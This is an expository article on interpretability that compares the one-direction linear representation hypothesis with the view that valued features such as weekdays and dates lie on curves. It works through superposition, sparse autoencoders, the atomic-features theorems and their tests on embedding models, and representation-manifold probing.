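# Whether a neural network feature is a single direction or a family of directions indexed by value

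## Activations, directions and what "linear" means

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer outputs one list per token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 entries. Such a list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point. This space is the layer's activation space, and the position of a single point in it has to encode everything the model has computed about a token by that layer.

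Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, try to work out what those points represent. They call a property of the input that the network represents a feature, such as the text being in French, a word naming a bridge, or the day being Tuesday. On the usual account, each feature has one direction in activation space, and a point's distance along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. On a rival account, a feature that takes values, such as a date, colour or count, has a separate direction for each value, so the feature as a whole traces a curve or a surface. Much of the argument between the two accounts comes from the word "linear", which people have used for several different claims.

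A feature's value is which instance of it is present, such as Tuesday rather than Friday for the day of the week. Its intensity is how strongly the feature is present. A diary entry headed "Tuesday" and a novel that mentioned a Tuesday three pages ago may have the same value but different intensities.

### Reading and changing a vector

An arrow's direction is the way it points, regardless of its length. All the positive multiples of one direction form a ray. The projection of an activation onto a direction is how far the activation reaches along it. To compute the projection, one scales the direction to length one, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is called the dot product. The cosine similarity of two arrows is their dot product divided by the lengths of both. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles (orthogonal)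 and −1 for opposite arrows. Cosine similarity ignores length, so if a network stores intensity as length, cosine similarity compares only values.

A subspace is the set of all points reached by adding multiples of a few directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the subspaces in which a cloud of activations varies most. It subtracts the average, picks the direction along which the points vary most, then picks the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The standard way to view a cloud in 768 dimensions is to plot its first two or three components, which leaves out any variation along the remaining ones.

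A linear probe tests whether an activation contains information about a chosen property. The researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label from the activation h, and checks the predictions on new inputs. In steering, the researcher instead adds a multiple of some direction to the activations during a run and observes how the output changes.

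The direction a probe reads generally differs from the direction one adds when steering. Suppose a two-dimensional network stores "Tuesday" along (1, 0) and "meeting" along (0.6, 0.8), with intensities x and y. Adding a positive multiple of (1, 0) makes "Tuesday" stronger, but projecting an activation onto (1, 0) gives x + 0.6y, which includes part of the "meeting" intensity. The weights that recover x alone are (1, −0.75), which point in a different direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If one re-describes activation space through an invertible matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes the inverse transpose of A applied to w. The two are therefore different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features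 Can a Language Model Store*, similarly split the hypothesis into linear representation (the network embeds features linearly) and linear accessibility (a linear function can read them back).

### The definition of 2022

The idea that directions carry meaning is older than today's language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". These vectors, called word embeddings, are what a network learns for individual words. The same offset seemed to turn many masculine words into feminine ones, as if the space had a gender direction. The result is less general than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies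 but less than 30% on a larger, more varied set.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the intuition the form that most later work has used. They call a representation "linear if features correspond to directions in activation space". Each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are active the activation is the sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

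The paper calls the coefficients x "values", although they measure intensity, meaning how strongly each feature is active. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the same sum with every direction scaled to length one, so the coefficient alone determines the feature's strength.

"Linear" here describes only the last step, from the list of intensities to the activation. The features themselves are usually complicated functions of the input, and detecting that a text is about a Tuesday may take many layers. Elhage and colleagues add that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which matters a good deal for weekdays.

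Elhage and colleagues offer three reasons why a network might store features as directions. First, a neuron computes a dot product with its weights and fires more the better the input matches them, so a layer naturally produces graded intensity along a direction. Second, a neuron in the next layer can read the feature with one more dot product, whereas a non-linear code would need extra layers to decode. Third, separate directions may let a network generalise from fewer examples. These are arguments about convenience, and the paper presents the general inefficiency of non-linear codes as an intuition. None of the three strictly requires a feature to have only one direction, since a neuron can take a dot product with any vector in a plane as easily as with one on a line.

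The sum can also have more terms than the space has dimensions. In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly orthogonal, but the number that can be almost orthogonal grows exponentially with n. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that an active feature also produces a little activity along every direction not quite orthogonal to its own. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were often active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Garg and colleagues recount a related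 result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If k of m features are active at a time, the number of dimensions needed grows only as k log(m/k), provided the decoder may be non-linear. For a million features with a hundred active, k log(m/k) is about 920, before multiplying by a constant factor.

Superposition makes feature directions hard to find, because there are too many of them to line up with individual neurons. Researchers usually look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the activations of the first. An SAE holds a large dictionary of directions, assigns each activation an intensity on every direction, and rebuilds the activation as the sum of the directions weighted by those intensities. Training penalises both poor rebuilding and the use of many directions at once. Because the 2022 formula is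 built into this design, an SAE will describe activations as sums of single directions whether or not the network organises them that way.

### One-dimensional and linear are separate claims

Lee and colleagues count five papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. The phrase also came to cover a wider range of claims. The strong form of the hypothesis applies to all the features a network uses, while the weak form applies only to some. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features it doesn't cover. It may still be enough for practical purposes, since according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), features that only partly meet the conditions for linearity are often good enough to steer with.

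The 2022 definition also had a more basic ambiguity. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a much larger open model, arrange the days of the week around a circle. A single direction cannot contain a circle, so this looked like a counterexample. Chris Olah of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2022 definition, replied that July in *Circuits Updates* (2024), the company's informal research notes. He conceded that the definition "conflates two importantly different claims", that every feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The 2022 paper had promised an appendix on multidimensional features, but the appendix never appeared.

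Olah would reserve the word "linear" for the second claim and gives it two conditions. The first is composition as addition, meaning that when two features are present together, the activation is the sum of what each contributes by itself. If a model reads "mardi" in a French text, its activation should be roughly a Tuesday vector plus a French vector, with the same Tuesday vector as in English. A feature that occupies a plane or larger subspace meets this condition if the subspace is almost orthogonal to the other features, though Olah notes that the condition does not strictly require this much.

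The second condition is that intensity acts as scaling, so a feature that is more strongly present has a longer arrow in the same direction. This greatly restricts the shape of a feature with many values, though it hardly restricts a one-dimensional feature. Each value must have its own ray, with faint versions near the origin and strong ones further out, so changing the value must change the angle. The whole curve must also shrink towards zero as intensity falls, or towards some other fixed point if the network adds a constant. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, build this into the formula by letting the direction vary with the input and using a separate non-negative coefficient for the intensity.

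Olah holds that these conditions matter much more than the number of dimensions. A layer's weights act on an activation as a matrix M, and M(x₁W₁ + x₂W₂) equals x₁MW₁ + x₂MW₂. One can therefore work out the weights' effect on Tuesday and their effect on French separately, then add the two. This works just as well if Tuesday is one of many arrows in a plane, so Olah expects that most existing methods would work for multidimensional features with little change. Without additivity, in Olah's words, "it's back to the drawing board", because the weights could no longer be analysed one feature at a time.

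The second condition does seem to fail in some cases. Lee and colleagues cite work by Róbert Csordás and others on gated recurrent units, an older kind of network for sequences, which can store a token's position using concentric layers like those of an onion. Distance from the centre indicates the position, so length encodes a value and can no longer serve as intensity. This departs much further from the 2022 picture than a circle of weekdays does. Engels and colleagues now take a similar view of their own finding, calling the circle linear in that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

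The revised definition is still provisional. Olah considers a third condition, that a linear function should be able to recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but leaves it open because he has not found the right formulation. The condition is hard to meet when a feature's directions form a curve, because neighbouring values have nearly parallel directions.

### Three ways to store a weekday

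A network could represent the days of the week, numbered from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, in different ways. It could put the number on a line, so that Tuesday is twice a fixed vector and Friday is five times the same vector. It could give each day its own direction, nearly orthogonal to the other six. Or it could rotate one direction within a plane by a seventh of a full circle per day. The calculations below assume each day is at full intensity.

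| | Number on a line | Seven directions | Circle in a plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 1 | 7, or fewer in superposition | 2 |
| Cosine similarity, Tuesday and Wednesday | 1 | about 0 | 0.62 |
| Cosine similarity, Tuesday and Friday | 1 | about 0 | −0.90 |
| Tuesday's arrow, doubled | Thursday | a stronger Tuesday | a stronger Tuesday |
| Monday's arrow plus Wednesday's | Thursday | both days, still legible | points towards Tuesday |

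The number line is a one-dimensional code, but it fails Olah's test because doubling the arrow changes the day, so the arrow's length can't also express how strongly the day is present. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call such features value-coding and call features that detect whether something is there presence-coding. In their example, a network stores the cosine of an angle, and scaling the activation gives a different cosine, which may be an impossible value, rather than a stronger version of the same one. Networks do learn such codes. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to judge which of two American cities lies further north or west. Two linear probes then recovered the coordinates of cities held out from the fitting, with an average R² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect).

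The number line's single coefficient cannot represent value and intensity independently. Suppose the network adds a second direction u for "some weekday is present" and scales everything by an intensity r, so that day n becomes r(u + nv). Each day then has its own direction in the plane containing u and v. Tuesday is the ray through u + 2v, and Friday is the ray through u + 5v. Sunday and Monday are still at opposite ends of this range of directions, even though they are next to each other in the calendar.

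Seven separate directions satisfy both of Olah's conditions and the 2022 definition. A threshold on one dot product picks out Tuesday at almost any intensity, and two days can be active together without confusion. But Tuesday is then no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday, and "midnight on Tuesday", an example of Olah's, has no natural representation. It is also unclear whether "weekday" is then a feature of the network or only a label that people put on seven features. That may not matter for a breed of dog, which is Engels and colleagues' example of such a code. But a hue or a time of day has no fixed list of values, so it is hard to see how many directions would be enough.

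On the circle, day n at intensity r sits at r·cos(2πn/7) along one axis of the plane and r·sin(2πn/7) along the other. The angle encodes the value and the length encodes the intensity, and the last day of the week sits next to the first. But the directions for neighbouring days overlap. A dot product with the Tuesday direction gives 1 for a Tuesday at intensity 1 and 1.25 for a Monday at intensity 2, so a neuron that detects Tuesdays by applying one threshold to that product can also fire for a strong Monday. Engels and colleagues found a shape with one more dimension in GPT-2. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first tracked intensity, so the full shape is something like a cone. The days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between.

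The empty stretches between the points leave the circle open to two interpretations. The seven points could be samples from one continuous feature, or they could be seven one-dimensional features that share a plane, as the toy network's five unrelated features did when they formed a pentagon. Superposition alone can explain why features are packed tightly, but not why Tuesday sits between Monday and Wednesday. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* singles out the ordering as the interesting part of the finding for this reason.

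The same kind of network can produce either arrangement. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress lists of which common words occur in passages of Wikipedia. When the compressed code had few dimensions, the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order. As they added dimensions, the ring disappeared and the months became nearly orthogonal, but the Roman numerals in the same network were still in order.

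## The view that a feature is one direction

Someone who holds that each feature is one direction can count the ring of weekdays as seven features, one for each day. They then have to explain why the days are arranged in order, but the ring doesn't show that any single feature has more than one direction.

The view has support beyond the arguments from convenience that came with the 2022 definition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* mentions layer normalisation, which rescales each of a language model's activations to a standard length. This removes differences in overall length but keeps the direction, which may push a network towards storing features as directions. The thesis also lists cases in which researchers found a single direction for sentiment, truthfulness or refusing a request, and used it to steer a model.

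### Some features or all of them

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that those cases support only the weak form of the hypothesis, which he considers well supported. The strong form covers all or nearly all features. It needs a different kind of evidence, because examples of directions don't show that a network contains nothing else. This matters because some researchers hoped to check a model's safety by listing all its features and inspecting each one, and that plan fails if the list leaves out features of another kind.

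Smith also distinguishes the strong hypothesis from an assumption that often accompanies it, that every direction has one meaning a person could understand. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which matches nothing in the program's input or output. A network could store such a counter along a single direction, and nobody would recognise it from the texts that activate it.

Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith also questions whether a network has to store everything it knows. A chess program may choose a move because it came out best in a search 200 moves deep, and the reasons for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole. This objection applies to curves as much as to single directions.

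In the discussion under Smith's post, one reader asked what experiment could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features nobody can interpret. Smith answered that a counterexample would be a mechanism that clearly does something in the network but is hard to express in terms of directions, and cited the work on weekday circles as evidence against a purely one-dimensional picture. Another reader argued that whether to expect a single direction depends on how a layer uses the property. If the layer has to make a yes-or-no decision about the property, there is one direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers. If it only has to combine the property with others, a subspace of several dimensions is enough. By that reasoning, a network that has to distinguish Tuesday from other days should have a Tuesday direction, but a network that only passes the date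 along need not have one.

Smith later became more sceptical, and wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong". But Smith finds the claim that a network's internal format consists of directions, whatever they mean, more defensible than the other versions of the hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false", though the version it rejects also requires a feature's direction to be the same in every context and independent of all other features' directions.

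### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, state the strong hypothesis precisely enough to prove things from it. Their postulate is that, for every input x,

f(x) = Az(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here f(x) is the model's vector for the input, with d entries. The M columns of the matrix A are unit vectors, which the paper calls atoms, and z(x) lists their intensities. No intensity is negative, and at most K are above zero for any input. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the active atoms might stand for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, England and a decisive victory.

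This is the sum from 2022 with stricter terms. It holds exactly for every input, so there is no remainder for a curve to explain. It also requires that, for some constant γ above zero, the length of Av be at least γ times the length of v for every list v with up to 2K non-zero entries. The limit is 2K because two inputs with K active atoms each can differ in up to 2K places. If A could turn such a difference into zero, two inputs with different features would have the same vector, and no later layer could tell them apart. Conditions like these still allow many atoms. Garg and colleagues, the same three researchers, had already proved that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read them linearly.

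Their first theorem is that a list of atoms has no equally efficient alternative. An alternative is another well-behaved dictionary of directions that reproduces f exactly, with at most k of them active at once. If z is rich enough, in a sense explained below, k cannot be smaller than K. An alternative with the same number of directions and the same K must be the same list in a different order. One with fewer directions must use at least twice as many at once for some inputs.

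Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space in the dictionary and shortens the daily description. But when the person sees a tree by itself, they have to describe it as "sidewalktree" plus a second new word, "nosidewalk". The dictionary then needs two words, just as it did with "tree" and "sidewalk", and the lone tree takes two words to describe instead of one. The ordinary words are therefore better if trees and sidewalks also occur apart.

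In the proof, richness means that, for every set of K atoms, the inputs using only those atoms vary so much that no finite number of smaller subspaces could contain them all. A rival dictionary has finitely many combinations of k directions, and each combination spans one subspace. So for each set of K atoms, one combination must span everything the atoms span, which takes at least K directions. If the rival uses exactly K directions at once and has M in all, each space spanned by K atoms is also spanned by K of the rival's directions. If two sets of atoms have only "tree" in common, their spaces meet in the line through the tree atom. The rival's two matching spaces meet in the same line, so the rival must contain the tree direction.

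The proof starts with a rival that has fewer than M directions and links each atom to the rival directions needed to build it. Hall's marriage theorem gives the condition under which each member of one group can be paired with a different member of another. If k is below 2K, a counting argument based on this theorem shows that each atom can be paired with a different rival direction. The rival must then have at least M directions, which is a contradiction.

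Smith gives an example that shows how much depends on richness. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three colour directions and three shape directions. An SAE with spare capacity could learn the nine combinations, such as "red circle", and use one direction per input where the original code uses two. If colour and shape are always at full intensity, the nine directions reproduce every vector exactly. They fail only if the two intensities can vary separately, because a faint red and a strong circle then add up to a vector that doesn't point along any of the nine.

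When richness does hold, the penalty for a smaller dictionary is usually far worse than doubling. A further theorem covers atoms in general position, which includes all but exceptional arrangements. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary one tenth smaller would need more than 300 directions at once for some inputs.

### Why larger dictionaries should keep the same atoms

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem doesn't show that atoms exist, and that one could even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis. Results from SAEs also give reason to doubt it. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features. In a larger SAE, several narrower features often replace a broad feature found in a smaller one, which researchers call feature splitting. Smith raised a similar problem in the LessWrong discussion. The strong hypothesis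 seems to imply that good SAEs should converge on a true set of features, and Smith knew of no evidence for this even in toy models.

The theory's answer is its recovery principle. Suppose an SAE has room for only m of the M atoms and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the m most common. The theorem says that the SAE approximately recovers every atom for which

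pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the threshold, so larger SAEs should keep the common atoms and add less common ones.

The hard part of the proof is showing that an SAE that reconstructs a set of atoms well must use one fixed set of learned directions for them. In principle, it could cover the atoms' subspace with many sets of directions, each responsible for a small patch. Well-behavedness limits this, because the best set of directions can't change much between nearby points. The proof shows that the SAE uses a single set throughout some region, and that this set spans nearly the same subspace as the atoms. Intersecting such subspaces then isolates individual atoms, much as in the first theorem.

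The theorem predicts that dictionaries will share features, but it gives no useful figure for how many. With K = 32, the proof's constant C is above 10^2900, so the inequality guarantees nothing for any SAE that leaves out atoms of realistic frequency. The paper calls the guarantee fairly weak and relies on simulations, in which SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of known atoms than the theorem guarantees.

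A third theorem extends the principle to nested features and offers an explanation of feature splitting. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every cat or dog is also a pet. If an SAE has one direction available for these atoms, it learns "pet" with a little of "cat" and "dog" mixed in, and the direction is active for both animals. If it has two, it learns pet-plus-cat and pet-plus-dog, and no feature is active for all pets. If it has three, it can learn all three atoms. A parent feature that disappears as SAEs grow should therefore reappear in even larger SAEs.

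### Three tests

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly so that a search system can compare it with the vectors of other texts. The researchers embedded about 90 million texts and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 directions, allowing 32 to 128 to be active per text.

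The first prediction is that many features of a small SAE reappear in all larger ones. The team counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and allowed each direction at most one match. The last column of the table compares each SAE with another of the same size that differed only in its random seed.

| Directions in the SAE | Matched in every larger SAE, Gemini | Matched in every larger SAE, Nemotron | Matched after a change of seed, Gemini |
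|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The figures of about 70% for the SAEs with 4,096 directions are the best result for the theory. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not due to chance. Features that are active in more texts also persisted more often, as the recovery principle predicts. The bottom row is less encouraging, because nearly half the directions in the SAE with 32,768 had no match when only the seed changed. Many directions in a large dictionary therefore can't be treated as atoms yet.

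The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts share features. The team trained SAEs with 16,384 directions on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of the SAE directions matched, compared with at most 15%, and typically 1%, of the directions that PCA found. Some pairs had texts in common, which probably increased the matches, but PCA had the same advantage. The largest SAEs for the two models also had about 11,000 features, or 8%, that were active on much the same texts, although the models have different activation spaces.

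A similarity of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If the twelve months were evenly spaced on a circle, January and February would have a similarity of 0.87 and would count as the same feature. Two SAEs that divide a curve at different points could therefore appear to agree. A stricter count in the same paper excludes any direction with more than one possible partner, which should remove most such cases. The range fell only slightly, to between 25% and 57%, so crowded curves can't account for much of the agreement between collections.

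To test the third prediction, the team looked for single SAE features that pick out nested categories: words by their first one or two letters, cities by continent and country, and species from kingdom down to genus. On average, the two largest SAEs recovered the categories best at every level. As predicted, a general feature for words beginning with "a" disappeared and then returned as the SAEs grew. In the smallest SAE, one feature was active for 96% of the test words beginning with "ab" and 88% of those beginning with "ap". In the SAE with 2,048 directions, the best "a" feature was active for only 24% and 34% of them, and separate "ab" and "ap" features covered the rest. In the SAE with 131,072 directions, a general "a" feature was again active for most of both groups, at 95% and 93%.

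However, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many directions per text as the largest ones. The paper concludes that splitting may come mainly from too tight a limit on active directions. That is compatible with the theory, which requires the right K, but it makes the return of "a" weaker evidence about dictionary size than it first seems.

The tests also bear on why related features have similar directions. Anthropic had found that an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge had neighbours for other San Francisco sights, such as Alcatraz. Peng and colleagues suggest that such directions are "molecules", each containing the same San Francisco atom, and that they should become less similar once an SAE has enough capacity to separate the atoms. On the rival account, Tuesday's direction stays near Wednesday's however large the dictionary is. For features that detect words by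 their first letters, the median similarity fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 directions to 0.008 in one with 131,072. But letters at the start of words have no obvious reason to lie on a curve, so the same measurement on weekdays or hues would be a better test of the two accounts.

### Whether a circle can satisfy the theorem

The first theorem requires every set of K atoms to occur in some inputs without any other atoms. No text model literally meets this richness condition, because there are finitely many texts of a given maximum length, and finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines. The condition is an idealisation, and a few missing combinations may do no harm, but a circle breaks it systematically.

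Suppose first that the atoms lie in the plane of the circle. Any three vectors in a plane can be combined, with positive or negative weights that are not all zero, to give zero. So if K is at least 2, a well-behaved A can contain at most two atoms in that plane. Non-negative combinations of two atoms reach only the wedge between them, so they cannot cover a full circle around the origin. The same condition rules out the pentagon in which the 2022 toy network stored its five features, if two of those features can be active together.

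The weekdays in GPT-2 lie on something closer to a cone, and three atoms arranged around a cone can reach all of it. But every point on a round cone needs at least two of the three, so none of them is ever active alone. The sets of K atoms that include only one of the three are therefore missing, and the theorem does not determine which three atoms are the right ones. One could rotate the three around the cone and describe the same points equally well. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that two atoms cannot be disentangled if they always occur together. Their recovery principle assumes that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other.

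A defender of single directions would therefore do better to give each value its own atom. This may work for weekdays, because a text can mention Tuesday and Friday together. It works less well for a feature that takes one value at a time. No word begins with both "a" and "b", so no single word activates both atoms, and every set containing the pair is missing. Also, every word that begins with "ab" begins with "a". The theorem on nested features only partly covers this second case. One can subtract a multiple of the "a" direction from the "ab" direction and compensate by raising the intensity of "a" whenever "ab" is active. The vectors stay the same, so the theory determines when each feature is active but no longer determines the direction of "ab".

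The uniqueness result is strongest for features that combine freely, such as topics, names and places in a text. It gives no reason to expect single directions where values exclude one another or where directions always act together, and curved features usually fall into one of these two cases. Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with atoms, and they rebuilt a ring of dates from the activity of twelve features, one for each month.

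The choice of models also favours the theory. In an embedding of a whole text, what matters is mainly which subjects are present and how strongly, which is what z measures. The reported circles come from the activations that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B compute for single tokens while predicting the next one. Such a model may also have to track quantities that change from one token to the next, such as the length of the current line, and its later layers compute with what earlier layers have stored. An embedding is the end of the computation, so stable directions in it can't show which form the model used in the intermediate steps. Peng and colleagues call the residual stream, the running vector for each token that successive layers read and add to, a natural next place to test their predictions.

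## The view that each value has its own direction

The atomic theory is weakest for features that take one value at a time, such as a date or a hue, and the rival view starts from these features. Modell and colleagues stated it most fully in 2025. They write a model's vector for an input x as

h(x) = ρ₁(x)v₁(x) + ρ₂(x)v₂(x) + ρ₃(x)v₃(x) + …

with one term for each feature present in x. The number ρᵢ(x) is the intensity of feature i and is never negative. The vector vᵢ(x) has length one and lies in a subspace that belongs to feature i, but it can point in different directions within that subspace for different inputs. For a text about a Tuesday, the weekday term contributes Tuesday's unit vector, and for one about a Friday it contributes Friday's.

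If vᵢ(x) is the same vector for every input, feature i has a single direction and its term varies only in length. If this holds for every feature, the formula reduces to the 2022 sum. The one-direction model is therefore a special case, so finding a single direction for sentiment or refusal is not evidence against the newer view.

The formula alone rules out almost nothing, though. One could posit a single feature whose subspace is the whole activation space and whose unit vector is always the direction of the activation. The view is informative about networks only if it restricts how the direction can change with the input.

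### Values with distances between them

The restriction starts from Modell and colleagues' definition of a feature, which doesn't refer to the network. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between every two of them. The distance must be zero only between a value and itself, be the same in both directions, and never exceed the total distance through a third value. The feature takes one of these values in each input where it is present.

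They then propose the continuous correspondence hypothesis, under which values and directions match one to one and a small change in the value makes only a small change in the direction. Formally, there is a continuous, invertible map φ from the feature's values to the unit vectors, and v(x) = φ(z(x)), where z(x) is the value in input x. The table shows what this implies for some kinds of feature.

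| Kind of feature | Example | Distance between two values | Shape formed by the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | The Eiffel Tower | None, as there is only one value | One direction |
| Tree | Species | Steps along the branches | Separate points |
| Interval | Years from 1900 to 1999 | Difference in years | A curve with two ends |
| Circle | Dates in the year | Days apart, by the shorter way round | A closed loop |

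The last column holds because φ is a homeomorphism, a one-to-one map that is continuous in both directions. Such a map can stretch and bend a shape but can't tear it or glue parts of it together. Continuity in one direction is not always enough. For example, wrapping the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1 once around a circle keeps nearby numbers close together. But neighbouring points on either side of the join come from opposite ends of the interval, so the map back to the numbers has a jump.

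Modell and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the set of values is compact, which means that every infinite sequence of values has a subsequence that approaches some value in the set. Suppose the directions of a sequence of values approached the direction of z while the values themselves stayed away from z. A subsequence of those values would approach another value, z′. Because φ is continuous, the subsequence's directions would approach the direction of z′ as well as that of z. Then z and z′ would have the same direction, which is impossible because values and directions match one-to-one.

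If dates are modelled as a circle, the hypothesis predicts that 31 December and 1 January have similar directions. This prediction would fail if the network numbered the days from 1 to 365 along a line, because the two dates would then be at opposite ends and the direction would jump at New Year. But the researcher chooses the metric space, and could respond to this result by concluding that the network treats the year as an interval, which would preserve the hypothesis. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reasonable initial guess, which may be hard to find for features such as emotions.

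The hypothesis also barely constrains features with only a few values. If "weekday" has only seven values, any seven different directions satisfy it, in any order, because there are no small changes in value that the direction must track. The same is true of the species in the table, whose family tree is encoded only in the distances. To explain why Tuesday's direction is next to Wednesday's, Modell and colleagues need a second hypothesis, which relates cosine similarity to distance.

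### Weekdays on a loop

On the circle of weekdays, the cosine similarity between two days depends on how far apart they are. It is 0.62 for neighbours and −0.90 for days three apart. With seven orthogonal directions, it would be 0 for any two different days, however far apart they are.

The orthogonal code makes up for this by letting a later layer read more from it. Suppose a neuron has to respond on Saturdays and Sundays. On the circle, it can use the direction halfway between the two. At full intensity, the projection onto this direction is 0.90 for the weekend days and at most 0.22 for any other day, so a threshold between these values separates them. But if the neuron has to respond on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, no direction will work, because a straight line crosses the circle at most twice and can only separate one unbroken run of days from the rest. With seven orthogonal directions,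 the neuron can pick out any group of days by giving those days a weight of one and the others a weight of zero.

The two codes can be seen as ends of a range. The circle uses one sine and cosine pair, which goes round once a week. Adding a second pair that goes round twice a week, a third that goes round three times, and a constant gives seven dimensions. With suitable weights, the seven days are then exactly orthogonal, yet they still lie in calendar order on one smooth loop, and a point between Tuesday and Wednesday can represent the midnight between them. So the low similarity between months that Prieto and colleagues saw in their roomier networks doesn't by itself rule out a curve. It would count against a curve if the network had intermediate dates to represent but no activations lay between the months.

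Weekdays in Mistral 7B seem to fall somewhere within this range. Modell and colleagues took the activations in which Engels and colleagues had found circles of weekdays and months, scaled them to length one, and plotted three principal components instead of two. Both circles bend noticeably along the third component. Olah of Anthropic had already warned against treating whatever lies outside the first few components as noise. A network may need to distinguish neighbouring values more sharply than a flat circle allows, and the extra bends could make this possible.

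### What later layers can read from a curve

Modell and colleagues give a more general reason for bending. Take a feature whose value z runs from 0 to 1, and suppose the network stores it on a straight line, h = u + zv. A linear function of h is then

w·h + b = (w·u + b) + z(w·v)

which is a constant plus a multiple of z. Whatever weights the next layer uses, it can only read affine functions of the value, meaning functions of this form. If z stands for a year, one neuron with a threshold can respond to every year after 1960 or every year before it, but it can't respond only to the 1960s.

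Now suppose the network also stores the square of z, along a direction of its own:

φ(z) = b₀(z)v₀ + c·v₁ + cz·v₂ + cz²·v₃

The four vectors are orthogonal, c is a small constant, and b₀(z) is chosen to make the total length one. A neuron that weights v₁, v₂ and v₃ by −3/16, 1 and −1 receives c(−3/16 + z − z²), or −c(z − ¼)(z − ¾). This is positive only when z is between ¼ and ¾, so the neuron can detect the middle half of the range with a single dot product. With powers up to p, the curve spans p + 2 dimensions and the next layer can read any polynomial of degree p or less. An arc in two dimensions would be enough if the layer only had to read z.

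The argument assumes that networks arrange their activations so that linear functions can extract as much as possible, which Modell and colleagues call "a sensible working hypothesis". But this arrangement takes up extra dimensions, which other features then can't use without interference. A later layer could also compute z² from z with its own neurons, so the bend saves that layer a computation but doesn't let the network compute anything new.

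Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, turned the argument into a method. Any curve can be written as u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …, with fixed vectors u and functions f of the value z. If the rest of the activation is independent of z, the functions of z that a linear probe can recover are the linear combinations of these f's, plus constants. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year, but Modell's probe also learns the target. It finds the smooth function of z that a linear function of the activation predicts best, then the best one uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A regression for each function then gives its vector u, and the functions and vectors together give the curve.

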